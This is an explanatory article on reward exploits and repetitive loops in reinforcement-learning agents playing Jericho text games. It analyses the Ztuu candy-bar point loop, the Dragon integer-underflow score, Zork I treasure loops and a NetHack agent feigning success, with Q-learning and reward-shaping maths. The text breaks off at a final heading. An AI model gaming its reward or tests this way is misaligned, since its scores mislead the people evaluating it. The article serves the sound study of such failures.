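# Reward exploits and repetitive loops in agents that play text-based games

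## What is a text-based game, and how does an agent learn from its score?

A text-based game, or interactive fiction, is a computer game that describes its world in writing and is played by typing short commands. Many of these games keep a score, which goes up as the player finds treasure, solves puzzles or reaches new places. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used them to test agents, which are programs that choose the commands themselves. Researchers usually train an agent by treating the points as reward. This works as long as earning points also advances the game, but some agents have learned to earn points without advancing the story.

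### A few turns of Zork I

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes a transcript of a trained agent playing Zork I, a treasure hunt that Infocom published in the early 1980s. The player starts in a field west of a white house, next to a small mailbox. The agent types "open mailbox" and the game prints a message that there is a leaflet inside. The agent takes the leaflet, walks south and then east around the house, and comes to a slightly open window. It types "open window" and then "west", its sixth command, which takes it into the kitchen and raises the score from 0 to 10. In the living room it pushes a rug aside, opens the trap door underneath, picks up a lantern and a sword, and goes down, which earns another 25 points.

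Two of these eleven commands raised the score. The reward for a command is the change in the score that follows it, so the rewards here were nine zeros, a 10 and a 25. Rewards can also be negative, because some games take points away.

The agent reads the game's reply to its last command, usually along with a description of the current location and a list of what the player is carrying. It can in principle type anything, but games like Zork I interpret commands with a parser, a routine that recognises a limited vocabulary and a limited set of sentence patterns. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that four words from a vocabulary of 700 give 240 billion possible commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. Other text-based games are choice-based and print a short list of options, which makes them far easier for a learning program.

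### Jericho and its aids

Jericho, the software that Hausknecht and colleagues released with their paper, connects agents to games written for human players, both Infocom classics and later work by hobbyists. According to Jericho's documentation page *Frotz Environment*, each command returns the game's reply, the reward, whether the game is over, and some extra information. Jericho detects the score only in games that it supports; others will run, but without any reward. The reward is only a number, so an agent can't tell from it whether the points came from solving a puzzle or from a quirk in the scoring code.

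Jericho also offers optional aids called handicaps. The most relevant here is the valid-action handicap, a list of the commands that would change the game's state. To build it, Jericho saves the game, fills the gaps in a command pattern such as "put ... in ..." with objects that are present, and runs the resulting command. If the game's internal record of objects and locations changes, Jericho adds the command to the list. It then restores the saved game and tries the next command. Jericho's quick-start guide lists the valid actions at the start of Zork I as "south", "open mailbox", "west" and "north".

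The list is incomplete because some changes don't appear in the record of objects. Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, had to add commands from walkthroughs by hand for eight of their twelve games. A command also only has to change something to be valid. Picking up a sword and dropping it are both valid, so an agent that chooses from the list can alternate between the two until the episode ends.

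For supported games Jericho supplies a walkthrough, a written list of commands that completes the game, and a stated maximum score. Researchers use the walkthrough as a reference for human play, though it is closer to a perfect game than to anything a first-time player would manage. The games differ a great deal on both counts, as the figures from Hausknecht and colleagues show:

| Game | Stated maximum score | Commands in the walkthrough | Average steps between rewards |
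|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn Court | 30 | 17 | 8 |
| Detective | 360 | 51 | 2 |
| Zork: The Undiscovered Underground (Ztuu) | 100 | 84 | 5 |
| Dragon | 25 | 101 | 9 |
| Zork III | 7 | 273 | 39 |
| Zork I | 350 | 400 | 9 |

Most experiments set a step limit, the number of commands after which the episode ends, and these limits vary widely. Hausknecht and colleagues stopped their learning agents after 100 valid commands. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also used a limit of 100 in *TALES*, a test suite for language models that includes 54 Jericho games, and they calculate that only 57% of the total score is achievable in that many steps. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used limits of 30, 50 and 70. *PriorZero* (2026) sets a different limit for each game, from 50 for Acorn Court to 500 for Zork I. Tuyls and colleagues start with a limit of 50 and later set it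 to the length of the longest past episode in the agent's current training sample, plus 50. Under a tight limit, an agent that plays the game as intended cannot reach the maximum score. A tight limit also caps what an agent can earn by repetition, so scores from the same game under different limits are not directly comparable.

### Return and the discount factor

The standard mathematical description of such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets text and has to infer the real situation behind it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the present command. In the notation of Tuyls and colleagues the process is a list of six things:

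$$\langle S, T, A, O, R, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible game states, $A$ the set of commands and $O$ the set of texts that the agent may see. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after a command, and $R$ gives the reward. The last item, $\gamma$ (gamma), is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much delay counts against a reward. A reward $r$ that is $k$ steps away is worth

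$$\gamma^k r$$

now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the 25 points under the trap door, ten steps ahead of the first command, are worth about 8.7 at the start of the game.

The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ onward, each discounted in this way:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

*A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) describes the agent's aim as finding a policy (a rule for choosing commands) that maximizes the expected discounted return. If the episode stops at a step limit, the return includes only the rewards up to that step. The scores in published tables are undiscounted totals of points, so the quantity that an agent learns to increase and the quantity that researchers report are closely related but not identical.

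### How DRRN learns

The deep reinforcement relevance network, or DRRN, appears frequently in work on Jericho, often as a baseline for new methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for choice-based games. One neural network turns the current game text into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each candidate command. A further function combines the two lists into a single number, the Q-value, which estimates the return that will follow if the agent types that command now. In Jericho, the candidates come from the valid-action handicap, which in effect converts a parser game into a choice-based one.

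DRRN chooses each command at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the Q-value (a softmax rule). It therefore mostly types the command with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another.

The estimates improve through Q-learning. After typing command $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and receiving reward $r_t$, the agent corrects its old estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \eta\,\bigl(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

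The first two terms inside the bracket add up to the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best command available next. The whole bracket is the error, or the target minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ (eta) sets how much of that error each update corrects. A neural network has no table of values to overwrite, so training adjusts its weights to reduce the square of the same error, using steps drawn from a memory of past play.

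For example, in the Zork I transcript, the agent's estimate for "down" was 31.94 just before the trap door. The command earned 25 points, and the best command in the cellar had a Q-value of 7.35. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and, for round figures, $\eta = 0.1$, the target is 25 + 0.9 × 7.35, or about 31.6. The error is about −0.3 and the new estimate is 31.91, so the agent had more or less finished learning this step.

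Suppose the same step happens early in training, when every estimate is still zero. The target for "down" is then 25, the error is 25, and the estimate rises to 2.5. The next time the agent is in the living room and types "take all" before going down, that command earns nothing, but its target is now 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so its estimate rises too. In this way, the reward raises the estimates of earlier commands, one command at a time. The transcript shows the end result, with estimates of 21.32, 23.47, 26.00, 28.88 and 31.94 for the five commands from the kitchen to the cellar. Each is about nine tenths of the next, as a discount factor near 0.9 would produce.

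The update rule contains rewards and estimates of future rewards, but it has no term for the plot, the ending or how much of the game remains. If an agent earns points twice in the same way, the rule counts them both times.

### Normalized score

Raw points mean little across games, when Zork III has 7 to give and Detective has 360. Papers therefore divide an agent's score in each game by that game's stated maximum and average the results. For $N$ games with scores $s_i$ and maxima $M_i$,

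$$\text{average normalized score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{M_i}$$

On this measure, DRRN scored 10.7% in tests by Hausknecht and colleagues, while an agent that typed common commands at random scored 1.8%. In Zork I, DRRN averaged 32.6 out of 350 points, or 9.3%.

Dividing each score by the game's maximum gives every game the same weight, so one point in Zork III moves the average as much as 50 points in Zork I. Starting scores can also inflate the result. Adventure begins at 36 out of 350, so an agent that achieves nothing there already has 10% unless evaluators subtract the starting score. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents*, a post that introduced Jericho to a wider audience, explains a completion rate of 100% as finishing the game with the maximum score, which assumes that points come only from progress. *Playing With AI* (2026),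 an experiment with language models as players, calls Zork I's points "a rough indicator of progress", which seems the safer description. An agent can also exceed 100% if the game's scoring code can award more than the stated maximum.

### Reward exploits and three kinds of loop

The best-known case of an agent scoring points without making progress comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to collect these points by circling in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark,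 assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

That is a reward exploit, a way to gain score that the game's author did not intend and that does not advance the game. The boat's circle is also a loop, and the total reward from each round of a loop matters a good deal. A moment later in the same Zork I transcript, the agent takes a painting from a gallery wall for 4 points and puts it down on the next turn for a reward of zero. If the game gave 4 points for every pick-up, "take painting, put down painting" would be a positive-reward loop, a repeatable sequence of commands with a positive total reward. It would yield 200 points under a limit of 100 steps and 1,000 under a limit of 500. Agents found an endless point loop of this kind in Ztuu.

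If the agent lost 4 points for putting the painting down, the same two commands would make a zero-sum loop, in which gains and losses cancel. The agent could keep at most 4 points from the loop, and only if the episode ended right after a gain. If neither command changed the score, the loop would be empty. Hausknecht and colleagues give an example of near-aimless circling in a game called Gold. The agent is TDQN, a relative of DRRN that assembles its own commands from patterns and vocabulary. During 27 commands that earned no points, it went in and out of a potting shed several times and back and forth between a clearing and a fork in the path. It ended the 50-command transcript with 9 points out of 100.

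Zero-sum and empty loops hold a score down because they take up steps the agent could have used to play the game. Only a loop that gains points on each pass inflates the score. Exploits don't have to be loops, though. The very high score that Tuyls and colleagues report for Dragon came from an integer underflow, a fault in the game's arithmetic.

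## Which exploits have agents found in text-based games?

Two papers on the Jericho games report trained agents that gained points through a fault in the scoring. In Ztuu, an agent found a loop involving candy bars that gave positive reward. In Dragon, an agent reached five times the stated maximum score, apparently through a jump in the score. Both papers mention the fault only in notes, but the Ztuu case is much better documented because its paper also prints a whole game command by command.

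### The candy bars in Ztuu

Ztuu is a short comic adventure that Activision released in 1997 as a prequel to Zork Grand Inquisitor. The player has orders to explore a newly discovered part of the Great Underground Empire and report back, with only a plastic sword and an unreliable brass lantern. The lantern matters because parts of the game are dark.

In *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained two agents on Ztuu and 32 other Jericho games. Both use Q-learning, as DRRN does, but they treat choosing a command as a reading-comprehension exercise. The game's text is the passage, a command pattern such as "break ... with ..." is the question, and the objects in the text are the possible answers. RC-DQN reads only the current text, while MPRC-DQN also retrieves the two most recent earlier texts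 that mention one of the same objects.

The resulting commands often look like nonsense, but some still work. When a command needs an object that the player isn't holding, many of these games make the player pick it up before responding to the verb. In Detective, one agent typed "blow paper" and got 10 points because the player picked up the paper before the game replied that blowing on it was no use. An agent that learns only from points has no reason to prefer "take paper".

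In the printed transcript of Ztuu, the agent starts by putting out its own lantern. It walks northeast into a tunnel, boulders seal the entrance behind it, and the game prints a warning that a grue (the monster that lives in the dark in the Zork games) is likely to eat the player. Hitting the lantern turns it back on and earns the agent 5 points. Three more moves take it to a souvenir stand, where a masked salesman sits behind a counter with four candy bars on it, one of them called Baby Rune. The agent's ninth command, "dig baby with mask", removes the salesman's mask. He turns out to be a grue and burns up in the light, which earns another 8 points.

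So the agent has 13 points after nine commands and has played rather well. It spends the remaining 91 commands at the souvenir stand:

| Commands | What the agent typed | Points gained | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | The opening described above | 13 | 13 |
| 10–11 | "dig baby with forever", "lower baby" | 2 | 15 |
| 12–28 | "take implementeers from baby", 17 times | 17 | 32 |
| 29 | "lower sword" | 0 | 32 |
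| 30–34 | "take implementeers from baby", 5 times | 5 | 37 |
| 35 | "lower baby"; the lantern goes out | 1 | 38 |
| 36 | "hit brass"; the lantern comes back on | 0 | 38 |
| 37–61 | "take implementeers from baby", 25 times | 25 | 63 |
| 62 | "take all" | 1 | 64 |
| 63–73 | "take implementeers from baby", 11 times | 11 | 75 |
| 74 | "lower implementeers"; the lantern goes out | 1 | 76 |
| 75 | "hit brass"; the lantern comes back on | 0 | 76 |
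| 76–87 | "lower implementeers", 12 times | 12 | 88 |
| 88 | "examine chicken" | 0 | 88 |
| 89–96 | "lower implementeers", 8 times | 8 | 96 |
| 97 | "drop baby" | 0 | 96 |
| 98–100 | "take bars from baby", 3 times | 3 | 99 |

Of those 91 commands, 86 earned exactly one point each. The agent's most frequent command, which it typed 58 times, was "take implementeers from baby", an attempt to take one candy bar out of another. The game displays "But it isn't there now" but still adds a point. Later the agent switched to "lower implementeers", which picks up the bar and drops it again, also for one point each time.

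The points seem to come from taking candy bars, not from dropping them. At command 97 the agent drops the Baby Rune, which it had been carrying since "take all", and gets no point. It earned a point when "lower baby" made the game pick up the same bar first. The simplest explanation is that the game adds a point whenever it handles a command to take a candy bar, without checking whether the bar moved or whether the player has already received the point for it. Presumably the game's author meant to reward each bar once. Guo and colleagues don't analyse the game's code, so this explanation rests on the transcript alone.

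The agent does more than repeat the last rewarded command. The lantern goes out twice while the agent is collecting candy points, and both times the agent's next command is to hit it. The game gave 5 points for this in the tunnel but gives none at the souvenir stand. Once the light is on, the agent goes straight back to collecting points. Its estimates must give relighting the lantern some value because of the points that follow.

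Some of the other interruptions are probably random commands. During training, the agents choose a share of their commands at random, which Guo and colleagues reduce from 100% to 5%. "Examine chicken" and "lower sword" look like random choices, though the transcript doesn't mark which commands were random.

Under a limit of 100 commands, the loop is no better a way to play Ztuu than the walkthrough, which reaches the full 100 points in 84 commands. The agent had 85 points at that stage. However, the loop was much easier to find than the 84-command solution, and its score has no upper limit, whereas a player who follows the walkthrough would have no points left to collect. At the rate in the printed game, another 100 commands would add about 95 points to the agent's score, provided that the lantern can always be relit.

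Both of Guo and colleagues' agents scored far higher in Ztuu than earlier agents. MPRC-DQN averaged 85.4 points and RC-DQN 79.1, against 21.6 for DRRN, 9.2 for KG-A2C and 4.9 for TDQN. Each new agent trained on 100,000 commands, or roughly 1,000 full-length games, while DRRN and TDQN trained on a million commands. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the game's "unbounded reward loops" in a note to their results, and they leave Ztuu out when they list the games on which their method improved most.

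Not every agent finds the loop. HEX-RL, the agent in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021), trained on the game's score plus a bonus for learning new facts about the game world. It averaged about 5 points in Ztuu, and its best score in the last 100 episodes was 9. That could be the 8 points for the salesman plus a single candy bar, in which case the agent reached the right counter but missed the exploit. Other commands could equally have produced the 9, since the score alone doesn't show which ones the agent used. For the same reason, it's unclear whether DRRN's 21.6 includes any candy points.

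### The score of 127 in Dragon

In William Stott's text adventure Dragon, the player can earn up to 25 points. Tuyls and colleagues report that their agent, XTX, averaged 96.7.

XTX stands for "eXploit-Then-eXplore". "Exploit" here has its usual reinforcement learning meaning of using what the agent has already learned, not taking advantage of a bug. Each episode has two phases. XTX first imitates some of its own best past games to return to a promising point. It then explores from there with a Q-learning policy called INV-DY, which adds a bonus for commands that a side network cannot yet identify from the texts before and after them. A variant called XTX-Uniform keeps the imitation phase but explores by choosing valid commands at random.

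The results in Dragon split cleanly between the agents with an imitation phase and those without one:

| Agent | Imitates its past games | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | No | −3.7 | 8.0 |
| INV-DY | No | −2.3 | 8.7 |
| RC-DQN | No | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| XTX-Uniform | Yes | 40.7 | 126.0 |
| XTX | Yes | 96.7 | 127.0 |

The averages cover the last 100 episodes of training, and the best scores can come from any point in it. All the figures are means over three runs. In a one-sentence footnote, Tuyls and colleagues attribute XTX's score to "an integer underflow bug". They don't give the commands that trigger it or say whether the fault is in the game or in the way Jericho reads the score.

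An integer underflow happens when a program subtracts from a number that is already at the lowest value it can store. A signed 8-bit number has 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. If a program subtracts 1 from −128, the result wraps round to the other end of the range:

$$-128 - 1 \rightarrow 127$$

The best score in Dragon, 127, is the highest value a signed 8-bit integer can hold, which suggests that XTX lowered the score until it wrapped around from -128 to 127. The agent's reward for losing that last point would be +255.

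Other scores in Dragon give some further support for this. DRRN, INV-DY and TDQN all have negative averages, so the score can fall below zero. XTX's best score was 127 in all three runs, which suggests a hard ceiling, and XTX-Uniform's best was 126.

It is unclear how the score could fall as low as −128. No reported average is below −5.3, and under XTX's initial limit of 50 commands, going from 0 to −129 would take an average loss of about 2.6 points per command. The score could fall more slowly later in training, when the limit can be longer, or some other number in the game may underflow and then feed into the score. Tuyls and colleagues diagnosed an underflow, but the account of a score sinking to −128 and wrapping round remains an inference.

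Whatever the exact sequence, XTX's method of choosing games to imitate makes it likely to repeat a lucky accident. It first draws a score $u$ from the set of different scores it has seen, with probability

$$P(u) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of those scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. It then picks a past game with that score, strongly favouring the shortest. Suppose the agent has seen every score from 0 to 8 and has reached 127 once. The mean is 16.3 and the standard deviation is 37.0, so 127 is about three standard deviations above the mean and gets a weight of about 20. The other nine scores together have a weight of about 6.5. The agent would therefore draw the 127-point game about three times in four, and since it trains its imitation phase on ten draws, seven or eight of the ten examples would contain the bug, even though it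 had happened in only one episode.

This fits the split in the table. DRRN had the same 800,000 training commands as XTX and never scored more than 8. INV-DY, XTX's exploration policy used on its own, did little better, with best scores averaging 8.7 over three runs. Random exploration was enough for XTX-Uniform to benefit from the bug. The comparison is weaker than it looks because XTX-Uniform's average has a reported standard deviation of 0.0 across its three runs, which would be a strange coincidence for an average over 100 episodes with random exploration. Perhaps the average comes from a single run.

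If the score does wrap round, the Dragon exploit gives the agent one large gain rather than a repeating loop of rewards, because the agent would have to lose another 256 points to repeat it. Any points it loses after the gain bring the score back down from 127, which may explain why the average is some 30 points below the best score. When XTX reaches the highest score in its sample of past games, it switches to exploring for the rest of the episode, and exploring in Dragon can lose points. The agent may also have failed to trigger the bug in some episodes.

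### Loops that do not raise the score

Guo and colleagues also print the transcript of a game of Zork I in which the agent keeps moving treasure in and out of a trophy case. The aim of Zork I is to collect treasures and put them in this case. By command 29 the agent has 47 points, mostly from entering the house and the cellar. It then returns to the house through a chimney and walks back and forth between the kitchen and the living room for ten commands without reward.

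The agent next takes out a clockwork canary, one of the treasures already in the case, and puts it back. It loses 1 point for removing the canary and earns 1 point for returning it. It does this five times in a row, and its score alternates between 46 and 47. At command 56 it puts a painting in the case for 6 points, and later it takes the painting out and puts it back twice, losing and regaining 6 points each time. It finishes on 53 points, so the last 71 commands of the game brought a net gain of 6.

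The canary loop nets zero points because Zork I bases the score on what is in the trophy case now, so removing a treasure cancels the points for putting it there. The painting also earned 4 points when the agent first picked it up in the gallery. When the agent later takes it from the case, the score falls by the full 6 points, not by 2, so the reward for picking it up evidently applies only once. Ztuu has neither protection for its candy bars, so an agent that handles the same object over and over gets 99 points there, with a sequence of commands much like the one that gains nothing in Zork I.

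In Dragon, one of Guo and colleagues' agents got stuck in a loop. It scored 7 points in its first 25 commands by buying a cardboard box (1 point), returning a silver bell to a troll (5) and finding some matches in a tree stump (1). It scored nothing in the remaining 75. It walked to a castle whose only entrance was a locked door and, according to the transcript's summary, typed "enter north" and "enter south" until it reached the limit of 100 commands. The last text in the transcript places the agent at a lake some distance from the castle, so the loop may have been less regular than the summary suggests.

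Repetition is less of a problem in the same paper's game of Detective. The agent catches the murderer at command 37, which earns 100 points and takes the score to 310 out of 360. The game then tells the player to go up to leave, but the agent mostly types "down" until the limit, and the game keeps replying that there is no way down. This loop is also empty, but the agent has already solved the case, so by repeating itself it lost at most the 50 points it had missed earlier. Hausknecht and colleagues also observe that agents can finish Detective without collecting all the points.

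### How common are these exploits?

Guo and colleagues report unbounded loops in only one of their 33 games. Tuyls and colleagues tested 12 of the same games and report a bug in one. That makes only two games with a known exploit.

These two cases are probably a minimum. Guo and colleagues' two agents played Dragon without finding the underflow, averaging 0.04 and 4.84 points, so several agents can evidently miss a serious fault in a game. Researchers can also miss an exploit that an agent has found. An average of 96.7 in a 25-point game is hard to overlook, but 85.4 out of 100 in Ztuu could have passed for good play if Guo and colleagues had not disclosed the loop. Both cases come from Jericho games, so they cannot show how common exploits are in other collections, such as the synthetic games that the TextWorld platform generates.

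*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour from machine-learning systems, 16 of them new accounts by the scientists involved. In one, from outside interactive fiction, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. This appears to match a known case in NetHack, a dungeon game that draws its map with keyboard characters, where the agent trained with a learned reward, which comes at least partly from a trained model rather than only from the game's score. If so, the case differs from Ztuu and Dragon, where the candy bars and the underflow really changed the score and the fault was in how the score was calculated. A hallucination changes how things appear in the game, so the agent could satisfy a test of success without doing what the test was supposed to detect.

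## Why does a learning agent settle into a loop?

A loop can raise the score without limit only if the game can return to an earlier situation with a higher score. A situation here is everything that affects what happens next, such as the player's location and possessions and which doors are open, but not the score or the move count. When the game returns to the same situation, the same commands should earn the same points again, unless the outcome is random.

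### The condition for a positive-reward loop

Let $c_t$ be the score just before command $t$, so that the reward is $r_t = c_{t+1} - c_t$. Over a loop of $n$ commands, the scores in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t = c_n - c_0$$

Now suppose that the score depends only on the situation, so that $c_t = f(s_t)$ for some function $f$. The loop ends where it began, which means $s_n = s_0$, and therefore

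$$c_n - c_0 = f(s_0) - f(s_0) = 0$$

In a game like this, every loop is zero-sum or empty, however long it is.

The Zork I game that Guo and colleagues print fits this rule. After command 56 the agent has 53 points, 44 of them from one-off events: 5 for picking up a jewelled egg, 10 for entering the kitchen, 25 for entering the cellar and 4 for picking up the painting. The other 9 are for treasures in the trophy case: 6 for the painting, 2 for the egg and 1 for the canary. Taking the canary out and putting it back therefore restores both the situation and the score.

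One-off points need a different safeguard, because a player can walk into the kitchen as often as they like. The game must record that it has already awarded the points for entering the kitchen, and that record is part of the situation. The player then can't get back to a situation in which entering the kitchen still earns 10 points.

The candy bars in Ztuu are an exception to the rule. Just before command 76 of the printed game, a Multi Implementeers bar is lying on the floor of the souvenir stand. The agent types "lower implementeers", the player picks the bar up and drops it, and the bar is back on the floor with the score one point higher. Each of the next eleven commands does the same thing. The only other change is that the lantern runs down, and the agent can relight it by hitting it. The agent relights the lantern at command 36 and earns a point with each of the next 38 commands before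 it goes out again. If we include the state of the lantern, the full loop is about 39 commands long and earns 38 points.

### Reward shaping and the bicycle

Researchers ran into the same problem in the 1990s with reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to teach an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

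The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the bicycle example to a short line of positions. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so with no discounting and no step limit, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each step back also subtracts 3 points, the two steps lose 2 points in total, the same as without any bonus.

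The general version of this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ (phi), called its potential, and add to each reward the quantity

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation after command $a$. Their theorem states that any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. One way to see why is to add up the discounted extra rewards along any path that starts at $s_0$. The sum is

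$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (This assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1 and that the potentials are bounded.) The total depends only on where the agent starts. It therefore changes the Q-values of all the commands in a given situation by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. As Klassen points out, this holds for every policy and not only for optimal ones, so the extra rewards also preserve near-optimal policies. That matters in practice, since trained agents are rarely optimal.

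Ng and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the process, any other form of extra reward may lead to a suboptimal policy. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published an earlier version of the main result in 1975, and the converse depends on an assumption about which transitions are possible.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to text-based games, because the score there is the whole reward and not an addition to some other reward. If the rewards in Zork I had exactly the form of $F$, every way of playing would be worth the same and the agent would have nothing to learn. The actual rewards are plain differences in score, without the factor $\gamma$. When the score depends only on the situation, the discounted return works out as

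$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\bigr) = -f(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f(s_{t+1})$$

With the discount factor of 0.98 that Guo and colleagues use, $1-\gamma$ is 0.02, so the agent's incentives are the same as if it received 2% of its current score after every command. It does best by raising the score early and keeping it high, and no loop can beat staying at the highest score it can reach. But the agent loses very little in a loop that lowers the score for a single command. For example, it loses 0.02 points by taking out the canary and putting it straight back.

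### What the candy loop is worth

A command that earns one point and can be repeated forever has a discounted value of

$$1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.98} = 50$$

With only $n$ commands left, the loop is worth $(1-0.98^n)/0.02$ points. In the printed game of Ztuu, the agent has 88 commands left when it types "take implementeers from baby" for the second time, so the loop is then worth about 41.5 points, ignoring interruptions.

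| Commands left | Points from the loop | Discounted value (gamma 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 88 | 88 | 41.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 49.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 50 |

The agent's estimate of the loop's value may differ from 41.5, because its input doesn't include the number of commands remaining. If training ignores the cut-off, the estimate should approach 50. If training treats the cut-off as the end of the game, about one loop step in 88 is treated as the last, and the estimate should be around 32. Either estimate is much higher than the 8 points for the salesman, the largest single reward in the printed game.

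Under a limit of 100 commands, the loop is also worth nearly as much as expert play in discounted points, the measure the agent uses. The printed game is worth about 45 points when discounted to its first command. The walkthrough collects 100 points in 84 commands, which would be worth about 49 if the points came at an even rate. To gain the other 4 or so points, the agent would have to find a long sequence of correct commands.

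The loop is also very easy to learn. Suppose that each update corrects a tenth of the error, as in the Zork I example earlier, and that the agent keeps typing the same one-point command in the same situation. Each update then changes the estimate $Q$ to

$$Q + 0.1\,(1 + 0.98\,Q - Q) = 0.998\,Q + 0.1$$

Starting from zero, the estimate after $n$ repetitions is $50(1-0.998^n)$. It passes 5 after 53 repetitions and 8 after 88, so a single game could be enough to make the loop look better than any one-off reward the agent has collected. A neural network doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the feedback is the same. The best next command is the one the agent has just typed, so each repetition raises the target for the next one. A reward at the end of a long puzzle has no such feedback, and its value has to propagate back through every command that leads to it.

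Once the agent knows the loop, it has reason to leave only if another part of the game offers a higher return. Imagine a detour of ten commands that earns a reward on the last command and ends back at the candy counter. During the detour the agent gives up loop points with a discounted value of 9.1, so the detour is worthwhile only if the reward is at least 11 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth only 10 points to the agent instead of 50, but the reward would have to be at least 17 points because the agent discounts the delayed reward more heavily.

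A limit of 1,000 commands would barely change what the agent learns, because the discounted value of the loop would rise by only about a fifth, from 41.5 to 50. The reported score would change far more, because published scores aren't discounted. If the agent kept scoring at the rate in the printed game, it would finish with about 950 points, against 100 for the walkthrough, so the step limit largely determines how suspicious the score looks.

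### Why loops that earn nothing also occur

None of this explains the canary, or an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms. An agent with an accurate Q-function would avoid these loops whenever there was any known reward elsewhere. I think the best explanation is that the agent has run out of known rewards and its Q-value estimates are slightly wrong.

In the printed game of Zork I, the agent reaches 53 points at command 56 and never scores higher. When Tuyls and colleagues trained RC-DQN on Zork I three times, its best score was also 53 in every run, so 53 is probably close to the limit of what this kind of agent has experienced. If it has never earned a point beyond that score, it has not learned a reason to prefer one harmless command to another, and its choice depends on small errors in its estimates.

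Errors in the agent's value estimates can last a long time inside a loop. Suppose that "east" and "west" earn nothing but both have an estimated value of 1 point. The target for each command is then 0.98, because the agent expects to type the other one next and discounts its value by 2%. An update that corrects a tenth of the error therefore lowers the estimate by only 0.002. It takes about 350 updates of each command to halve a value that should have been zero. Q-learning also uses the highest estimate among the available commands, so it tends to pick up overestimates and pass them on.

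There is more direct evidence of wrong estimates earlier in the same game. The agent is carrying the painting when it enters the living room with command 32, and the trophy case is open. Putting the painting in the case at once would have earned 6 points. Instead, the agent goes through the walking and canary loops first and puts the painting in the case at command 56, 23 commands later than it could have. Discounting reduces the 6 points to 3.8 over that delay. The agent loses almost nothing from the loops themselves, but it loses over 2 points from the delay, and an agent with accurate estimates would not have waited.

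Agents also loop because they have little or no memory of what they have just done. Apart from random choices, the agent types whichever command has the highest estimate for the text in front of it. If two commands bring it back to the same text and its estimates have barely changed, it will choose the same two commands again. MPRC-DQN also reads two earlier texts, but in a short loop those repeat as well. By the end of training, a random command interrupts the loop only about every 20 steps. The walk between the kitchen and the living room ends when the agent closes a window for no obvious reason, which may have been a random command.

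The game's replies don't help much either. Zork I prints "Done." whether the agent puts the painting in the case for 6 points, the canary for 1 point or a sword for no points. Guo and colleagues add the room description and the player's inventory to each reply, so the agent can see what is in the case. But they leave out the score and the last command, and nothing in the text shows that the agent has already taken the same actions.

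In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested what happens when the text reveals even less. They trained DRRN on 12 Jericho games, and in one version they cut each game text down to the name of the current location. The average normalized score fell from 0.21 to 0.12, while the average best score fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. In Detective, the agent that saw only location names once reached 350 points but averaged 86, compared with 290 for the normal agent. It could find good sequences by chance but couldn't repeat them reliably, presumably because too many different situations looked the same. Yao and colleagues didn't count loops, so this supports the explanation only indirectly.

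### Learning the score without reading

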